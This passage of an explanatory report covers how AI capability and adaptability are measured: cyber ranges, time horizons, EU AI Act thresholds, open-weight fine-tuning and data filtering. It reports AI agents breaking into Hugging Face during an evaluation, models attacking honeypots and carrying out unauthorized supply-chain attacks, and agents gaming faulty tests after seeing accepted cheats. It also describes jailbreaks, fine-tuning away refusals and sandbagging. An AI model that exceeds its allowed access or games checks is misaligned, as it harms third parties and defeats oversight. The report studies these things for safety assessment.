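The rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release, but it didn't prohibit release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks. On tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software monitors for misuse that the model doesn't refuse. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and a programme for defenders was planned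 for later. OpenAI then judged that these measures reduced the risk enough, and released Astra later that month.

So the same company wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, and decided that its safeguards were adequate. This makes independent results valuable, even when they come after the release.

### A network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

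Designers of such ranges usually plant a chain of weaknesses for the model to find, but AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models can discover and exploit a path through such a network by themselves.

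On 1 December the institute published its results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. Eleven successes in 11 runs is strong evidence, but a model with a true success rate of 76% would still succeed in all 11 about one time in 20, and all the runs were on one network.

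The test conditions affect how to interpret the scores. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was well secured but had no active defenders.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. That seems right for the second condition, since the models worked out an attack on a hardened network with no human help. But the evidence comes from a single target, and real companies have staff who respond to alarms.

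Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Scout works the same way. AISI set out to measure a capability, but removing the planted route also made the test depend much more on adaptability.

By the time AISI published, OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold no longer distinguished between the company's newest models. Pogorelec (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, reported in October that a cheaper model had also reached it, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A threshold meant to warn of danger doesn't need to rank models, as long as it triggers at the right time. But Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a much more dangerous successor would not trigger anything further.

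### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which has no fixed ceiling. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only a few minutes itself.

To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve:

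P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β is the slope, or how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the standard model of testing, with log₂ h as ability and log₂ t as difficulty.

If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a four-hour task is two doublings longer than its horizon. The bracketed term is then 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the model should succeed about σ(−1.2) = 23% of the time. On a 15-minute task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon, it should succeed about 77% of the time.

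METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at roughly 50 minutes. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR called this measurement extremely noisy because the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks.

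虎嗅网 gives a figure of 12 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which is no higher than the figure for Opus 4.6, although Astra is clearly the stronger model. The figure is second-hand and may be wrong. It is also what one would expect from a test that has too few long tasks, because the tasks limit what the test can measure even though the formula has no upper limit.

METR lists other limits:

- The human times come from people who are new to the project. Someone who already knows the code can be several times faster, so a "four-hour task" may be an hour's work for the person who normally does it.
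- The tasks are tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, a program can usually score them, and the model rarely has to deal with other people. Models do worse on messier tasks.
- Horizons differ widely between fields, so a figure for software is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

A long horizon on ordinary programming isn't dangerous in itself. AISI makes the measure more relevant to risk by using only cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for horizons at 80% reliability. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Newer models then exceeded the 4.7-month projection too.

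### Getting a model to do its best

A capability test can produce a low score because the tester did a poor job. This error can be large. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games ranged from 13% to 95% depending on the harness.

Time limits can have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes. A higher limit might have given longer horizons.

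Evaluators try to avoid underestimating a model's abilities in several ways. AISI turns safeguards off so that a refusal doesn't look like an inability. OpenAI tested Astra with the access it gives to approved defenders, which allows more than the ordinary product does. Requiring a company to act when it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability also helps, because a weak or ambiguous test no longer counts in the model's favour. Google DeepMind's early warnings also leave some room for error.

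These measures work well when poor testing understates a model's abilities. They help much less when the model deliberately underperforms, because more time and better tools don't stop it from doing so.

### Dangers that nobody listed

In July 2026, agents running a cyber evaluation for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be solving test problems meant to measure whether models could carry out attacks.

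Afterwards OpenAI turned the incident into a test. It gave models the hardest problems from the same evaluation, along with "honeypots", which are decoy targets that a model might attack instead of solving the problem. This is a sensible way to learn from an accident, but it can't be used until one has happened.

Evaluators also try to find unexpected capabilities in advance. They let experts explore a model freely, as OpenAI did with the browser and the operating system, or build tests without a planned solution, like Zero Energy. Companies also add new categories, as Google DeepMind did when it added harmful manipulation to its framework in 2025. These methods widen the search, but somebody still has to think of each category. Zero Energy, which could reveal an unexpected route through a network, could not reveal a talent for fraud.

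A measure of adaptability could help here. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra never failed a completed run. On ARC-AGI-3, under the standard harness, they scored 7.8% and 62.7%. An assessor who saw the ARC-AGI-3 jump in September had a reason to look for new dangerous abilities, even though its games have nothing to do with hacking. Two models are weak evidence of a link between the scores, especially since Astra was better than its predecessor at almost everything. Still, a sharp rise in general learning ability is a good reason to repeat old tests and invent new ones. Testers could also directly measure how fast a model learns a particular dangerous skill.

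### Right once or right every time

Whether an assessor should care more about a model's best performance or its reliability depends on the danger. For misuse, even an unreliable ability is dangerous because an attacker can usually try again, so testers are right to look for the best a model can do. A model that completes an attack 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a failed one may alert the defenders.

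Reliability matters more when people depend on the system. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a 50-step job without a mistake only 22% of the time, if its errors were independent. That could be a serious problem in a hospital or a power station, and a dangerous-capability threshold would not detect it.

On METR's curve, the tasks a model completes half the time can be far longer than those it completes dependably. 虎嗅网's figures for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%, imply a slope of about 0.41. Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a task length of about 19 seconds. The model in the earlier example, with a one-hour horizon but a steeper slope, would reach 99% on tasks of 18 seconds. Extrapolating this far is unreliable, but it shows why a twelvefold difference in horizon need not mean any difference in dependability.

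Evaluators repeat each task and report success at more than one level of reliability. AISI, for example, gives its cyber time horizons at both 50% and 80% success rates. Repeating tasks makes an evaluation more expensive, and confirming a success rate of 99% or higher takes a great many runs.

### Able to, or inclined to

OpenAI's honeypot tests are useful because they show what a model does when it has a choice, which capability tests don't. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoy targets 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

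Astra is also the more capable attacker of the two. Accurate measurements would therefore lead an assessor who looked only at capability to rate it as the more dangerous model, and one who looked only at the honeypots to rate it as the safer one.

Propensity also depends on the situation. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both can be true, because a model can respect limits in one setting and ignore them in another, so neither result alone justifies calling Astra better or worse behaved than its predecessor.

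OpenAI's framework excludes propensity from its definition of Critical but considers it when choosing safeguards. A model at that level needs safeguards against both misuse and harmful actions of its own, so OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically. Separating capability from propensity is reasonable because a developer can change a model's tendencies with more training, and an attacker who steals the model may be able to change them back. Good behaviour in tests therefore shouldn't lower the capability rating.

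Capability also determines how much a low rate of bad behaviour matters. A model that cheated in 1% of its jobs would cheat 100 times in 10,000 jobs. Most of those cases might be no worse than a faked test result, but a single case could be serious if the model can take over a company's network in 15 hours.

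## The EU AI Act: a law that counts both tasks and adaptability

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to any company that offers AI in the EU. Companies can change their own thresholds, but only the EU's legislators or, on some points, its executive, the European Commission, can amend the Act. Companies need to know which rules apply to them, so the Act has to define its terms, and its definitions draw on both task performance and adaptability.

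### Adaptiveness is optional

*Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define adaptiveness as self-learning that changes a system's behaviour during use, so that the same input can later produce a different result, and call it "facultative and thus not a decisive condition". Archive would therefore count as an AI system even if it never updated its records, although Wang would call it mere computation. A system must, however, be able to infer. Systems that learned from data can do this, and so can expert systems that reason from rules written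 by specialists.

Adaptability still has some bearing on whether the law covers a system. The Commission's guidelines exclude some simple tools that infer in a narrow way, such as linear regression used to speed up standard optimization, because they have limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". So a system can fall outside the law for being too rigid, even though it doesn't have to learn after release to be covered. The exact boundary is hard to identify. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

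It is also unclear whether a language model with fixed parameters counts as adaptive. If its harness saves notes from one job to the next, it may answer the same question differently next week, which seems to fit the Commission's description of adaptiveness. Adaptiveness is optional under the Act's definition, so the model can be classified as an AI system without settling this question.

### A wide range of tasks

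The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It defines them by task performance, as models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, and Google DeepMind's levels of AGI have the same gap.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explains that it can't feasibly list the tasks a model must be able to do to count as general-purpose, so it uses a rough test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions, and these depend on which tasks a model can do. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even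 if its training took 10^24 operations.

The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

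The Act's standard for high-impact capabilities moves as models improve, as the Commission confirms. OpenAI's Critical threshold, by contrast, describes particular abilities that stay the same. Under the Act, a model released in 2028 with the abilities of today's best might no longer have high-impact capabilities, although it could break into the same networks. One defense is that one more model with a widespread ability adds little danger, but the moving standard makes the category hard to define precisely. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it.

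### Two kinds of score in one criterion

Under *Article 51*, in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model can be classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Before deciding, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, its training data, the amount of computation used to train it and its reach.

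Another criterion, on benchmarks and evaluations, covers both task performance and adaptability. It lists the number of tasks a model can do without additional training and, right after that, its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks", along with autonomy and access to tools.

Suppose one general-purpose model has Archive's strengths and another has Scout's. The first can do 900 of 1,000 test tasks immediately but never improves with practice. The second can do 600 immediately and 950 after a day's practice. The first does better on the number of tasks and the second on adaptability, but Annex XIII doesn't set weights for combining the two, a unit for adaptability or a limit on practice.

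Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. This is reasonable for a decision about a single model, where good reasons matter more than a formula, but it means a company can't work out in advance what the Commission will decide.

### Why the law counts operations

A model can also enter the category before anyone has tested it. Article 51 contains a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For many language models, the Commission suggests this estimate:

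C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

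This model's estimated compute is 20% above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be between 0.84 × 10^25 and 1.56 × 10^25.

Compute has a big practical advantage over scores of either kind, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Developers plan computing budgets in advance, and they have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Compute also doesn't depend on the choice of test or the quality of the harness, and a model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming.

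The Act uses compute as a proxy for capability because models with more parameters and training data have generally been able to do more. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It is a worse proxy for adaptability, since the same number of operations could produce a system like Archive or one like Scout.

A company can contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proving, for example with benchmark results, that its model isn't among the most advanced. Safeguards don't exempt a model, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. OpenAI's framework similarly separates a model's capabilities from its safeguards.

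### Where compute fails

Models trained more efficiently can fall below the compute threshold. If a better training method halved the compute needed for the model with 200 billion parameters, the total would be 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, and the presumption would no longer apply to a model with the same abilities.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "parent", can widen the gap. The Commission lets the developer leave out the compute that trained the parent. The developer does have to include the compute the parent used to write the training text, unless that text is publicly accessible. In this made-up case, the parent has 400 billion parameters and the student has 30 billion:

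| Step | Calculation | Operations | Does it count towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the parent on 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Having the parent write 5 trillion tokens | 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion | 4.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the student on those tokens | 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion | 9.0 × 10^23 | Yes |

The student's total is 4.9 × 10^24, about half the threshold. The student might have learned many of the parent's skills, including dangerous ones. The Commission could still designate it under Annex XIII, but only if someone noticed it.

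The total also leaves out the compute a model uses after release while working on a problem, which can make a large difference to its performance. More compute raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, and a better harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's on ARC-AGI-3, both without extra training. A model just below the legal threshold could make similar gains without its total increasing.

Others make the opposite complaint, that the threshold covers too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules for these models assumed that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update it and to explore thresholds based on capabilities. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on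 updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July.

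Raising the threshold would spare companies whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would also leave more small, efficient models below it. The Commission would then have to rely more on Annex XIII to identify the dangerous ones. According to LexisNexis, the same internal note gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, presumably those in Annex XIII.

### Learning new tasks in the Code of Practice

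Companies with models in the systemic-risk category can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists 14 kinds of capability that could be sources of systemic risk, including "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks", the ability to operate autonomously, and long-term planning. A separate list covers propensities, such as a tendency to seek power or to collude with other models.

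Companies use these lists to compile the risks a model might pose, analyse where each could come from, and decide which are systemic. Whatever they find, they must also assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Adaptability is not one of the four, which makes sense because learning quickly is not a harm in itself. But its omission means a company can consider adaptability without measuring it.

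The Code also requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities. A company could base a tier on how fast a model learns to attack unfamiliar networks, or on the share of its attacks that succeed, which is easier to measure.

Under another provision, a company need not bring in outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. If Scout scored slightly below Archive on such benchmarks and nobody had measured how quickly Scout learns, its developer might honestly report that it knew of no such difference. Open-ended testing, which the Code requires in a full assessment, might reveal a difference, but a company that trusted the benchmarks would have less reason to do that testing.

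### Britain's two characteristics

The UK government gave adaptability a more central role in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It characterized AI by adaptivity and autonomy and left existing regulators to work out the details in their own sectors. It chose these characteristics because they cause problems for regulators. Adaptivity can make a system's results hard to explain, and autonomy can make it hard to decide who is responsible for them.

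Adaptivity in the British white paper was broader than adaptiveness in the EU's definition. It covered systems trained only once, before release, as well as those that keep learning, so Archive would be adaptive under the white paper but not under the Commission's guidelines. This breadth suited a policy meant to cover AI in general, but it did not help identify the most dangerous systems, since nearly all modern AI involves training.

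The white paper's description never became a legal definition, and the next government focused on the most powerful models instead. The UK government's *Government response on cyber security for AI* repeats a promise from the 2024 King's Speech to place binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". Parliament has not yet passed such a law. It would have to define "most powerful", and the white paper's concept of adaptivity wouldn't help with that.

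### Has a regulator measured adaptability?

No regulator appears to have published a measurement of a model's adaptability under the AI Act. The rules have been enforceable for only four months, since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine their developers, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of substantive enforcement"). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office could have asked for results on learning without announcing that it had.

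The office is also still gathering advice on how to test. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk. The office couldn't just adopt ARC-AGI-3, because the leading models already score near the maximum under the provider adapter and the benchmark contains no dangerous tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute has come closer to a suitable test with Zero Energy, a network with no deliberately planted way in, but the institute is not a regulator and reports success rates rather than learning speed.

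So far, events have pushed enforcement towards incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared in October, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. If the office doesn't test models itself, it will probably depend on companies for evidence about adaptability too.

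## Measuring how quickly a system acquires a dangerous ability

A company worried about one dangerous ability can test whether a model has it, or test how well the model learns in general. It can also measure how much data, computation or experience the model needs to become good at the dangerous task. This amount is the model's learning requirement for that task.

Suppose two models, Quick and Slow, each succeed in 2 out of 100 attempts to break into a test network, and the company's threshold is 50. Both fall below this fixed capability threshold, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. But Quick would reach the threshold after further training on 100 examples, while Slow would need 100,000. One person could therefore make Quick dangerous, whereas doing the same to Slow would be a large project.

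A model that already passes the test needs no further training, so it scores zero. Unlike Chollet's formula, this measure doesn't penalize prior knowledge. If Quick needs only 100 examples because it already had most of the ability, it is just as close to being dangerous as a model that started with less and also needs 100.

How quickly a model can acquire a dangerous ability matters most for open-weight models. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model and fine-tune it (train it further).

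### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. One question it wanted to answer before the release was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High", the level of concern below Critical, for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to teach the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately,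 in cyberattacks.

Removing the refusals took little effort: the refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its other abilities. Changing what a model tends to do can therefore take far less effort than giving it a new ability.

Adding ability was harder. The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. Even so, it beat o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3. Its gains in cybersecurity were within the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures on those networks came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which practice at hacking didn't fix.

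OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached High. The result shows that this amount of training by this team was not enough, but not how much more would have been needed. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability because their training data was limited and their harness was simple. They also didn't restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

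### Taking the knowledge out beforehand

Developers can also try to make a dangerous ability harder to learn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on either ordinary text or the same text with documents related to biological threats removed. They tested the models with proxy questions about facts that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

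For comparison, the researchers applied a safeguard called circuit breaking to some unfiltered models. It disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject after the model has learned it. On ordinary tests, filtering and circuit breaking suppressed the biology knowledge about equally well.

The models behaved differently when trained further. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, even when the new training text was unrelated encyclopedia articles, presumably because the knowledge was still in the model. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after the longest attack, which used 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. Like the hypothetical Quick and Slow, the two kinds of model had similar scores at first but needed very different amounts of training to acquire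 the ability.

It is unclear whether 300 million tokens is enough protection. That is about 0.06% of the text the models were originally trained on, and the attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run thousands, but they expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 documents, which had cost over $200,000 to create along with the accompanying tests, or about $8 per document. At that price, Quick's 100 examples would cost about $800 and Slow's 100,000 about $800,000. Truly dangerous material would probably cost more, because few people have the expertise to write it.

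Filtered models also made good use of a passage containing the answer when it was included in the prompt, a weakness of filtering that counting training tokens doesn't reveal. A model that needs many training tokens to learn a dangerous ability could therefore still help someone who supplies the missing information. Circuit breaking fixed this weakness, but none of the defences withstood further training and supplied text together.

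O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as writing abusive text, which a model can do without specialist facts.

### Counting the tokens

Two follow-up studies in 2026 used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents gave a figure of about 1/30. Both figures describe the original training, so they don't show how much fine-tuning an attacker would need. The effect of filtering grew with model size,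 which is encouraging for using the method on larger models.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, come closer to measuring learning cost directly. They count how many tokens of medical text a model needs in fine-tuning before it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. For each model they use whichever training settings get there soonest, as a competent attacker would. Their own safeguard starts with filtering and then, at intervals during the original training, pushes the model to get worse at some of the medical text that the filter removed. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

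| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed | Multiple of document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then "unlearning" after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Glarou and Jaggi's method | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Before any fine-tuning, the unlearned model did worse on medical questions than the model with Glarou and Jaggi's safeguard. An assessor who relied on that test would have judged the unlearned model safer, although it needed only about a fourteenth as much text to recover.

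Even the best figure in the table is only about 0.01% of the text in the model's original training. The new method's lead over token filtering on medical questions, as opposed to predicting medical papers, had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

Measurements of how much training a model needs to acquire an ability are also hard to compare across studies. Filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of training in *Deep Ignorance* and only 0.10 million here, but the two studies used different subjects, models and definitions of recovery. Such a measurement means little unless it specifies the level of skill that counts as success.

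### Efficiency at AI research

Assessors also watch for the ability to do AI research, because a system that helps build better AI could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is one part of AI research.

The test has eight open-ended tasks of the kind that AI companies work on, such as choosing training text for a language model. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out. A model therefore gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best expert attempt at each task became the baseline. The score is

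compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time, for the same result

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a final result and the model matches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model's final result is worse than the expert's, the comparison uses the time the expert took to reach that result. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to doing the expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17. The estimate is rough because it comes from only eight tasks, and the 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37.

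The multiplier combines features of both families of definitions. The task is fixed and matters for risk, as in a capability test, but the score depends on how much experimenting the model needs, as in a process-based definition. The multiplier measures how efficiently a model learns the answer to a research problem, so it isn't quite the learning cost of Quick and Slow, which here would be the amount of training needed to turn a poor researcher into a good one.

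The best models have improved much faster in efficiency than in final results. Since December 2025, their compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months. Their final results relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A likely reason is that progress on a task slows as a run goes on, so a slightly better researcher passes the expert's final result much sooner. An assessor who recorded only final results would have missed the acceleration in efficiency.

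A researcher's efficiency matters because experiments need scarce computing time, and doubling that efficiency has the same effect as letting the experiments run for twice as long. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, with good reason. The tasks have quick, clear scoring, which real research often lacks. On four of the tasks, hiding the scoring rule roughly halved the multipliers of two earlier Claude models, although the sample was too small to be sure. None of the 540 model submissions they classified included a component new to the research literature.

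Like ARC-AGI-3, the multiplier also doesn't count the model's own thinking. This makes little difference here, because a run with Opus 5.5 cost an average total of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

### A system that goes on learning

A system that learns while it works can acquire new abilities without anyone fine-tuning it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, described such a system as his company's goal in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He pictured "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which would know little at first and would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the job. He agreed with Patel's suggestion that superintelligence would then mean a mind that can learn every job, not one that can already do them all. He expected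 a gradual release, with a period of trial and error.

Sutskever also said that nobody yet knew how to build such a system. Others are trying, including Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed. They have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

A test before release would measure only what such a learner could do at the time, as with the adaptive systems Wang described. Testers could also measure how fast it learns the tasks they give it, but not what it will be able to do after a year of use in a bank or a hospital.

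Knowing how much practice a system needs to acquire a dangerous ability can at least help assessors decide when to test again. Suppose a system needs 1,000 practice attempts to reach a dangerous level, and its ordinary work gives it 50 a day. It will get there in 20 days. If 1,000 copies pool everything they learn, they make 50,000 attempts a day and reach the same total in about half an hour. Real pooling would probably be less effective, because attempts made at the same moment can't build on one another. Still, the prospect of copies combining what they learn, which Patel raised, means assessors need to know how many copies there will be and what they share.

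### When one example is enough

Agents can change their behaviour after release even if their parameters stay fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. Correct code failed that test, so agents could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the faulty answer. Their instructions were not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete.

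When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Several other models showed the same pattern. With GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

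The agents here learned from one example, but they mainly acquired a propensity to cheat. Some had cheated without any example, so they already had the ability. The label seems to have worked as permission, because agents copied the same cheat far less often when the record marked it as rejected. Even a sentence explaining that code counts as accepted once it passes the tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Seeing working code probably helped too, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had read the cheat and, in nearly every case, rejected it.

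After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. A harness that preserves more of an agent's history might therefore preserve more of its bad habits, though Vaid didn't test that.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Models differ in how much cheating they must see before they cheat too, and testers can measure this by showing a model no cheats, then one, then several. Vaid recommends that evaluations of the most advanced models let agents see one another's graded work. The evidence is narrow, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of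 the experiments. But it shows that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

### Is learning cost a usable measure?

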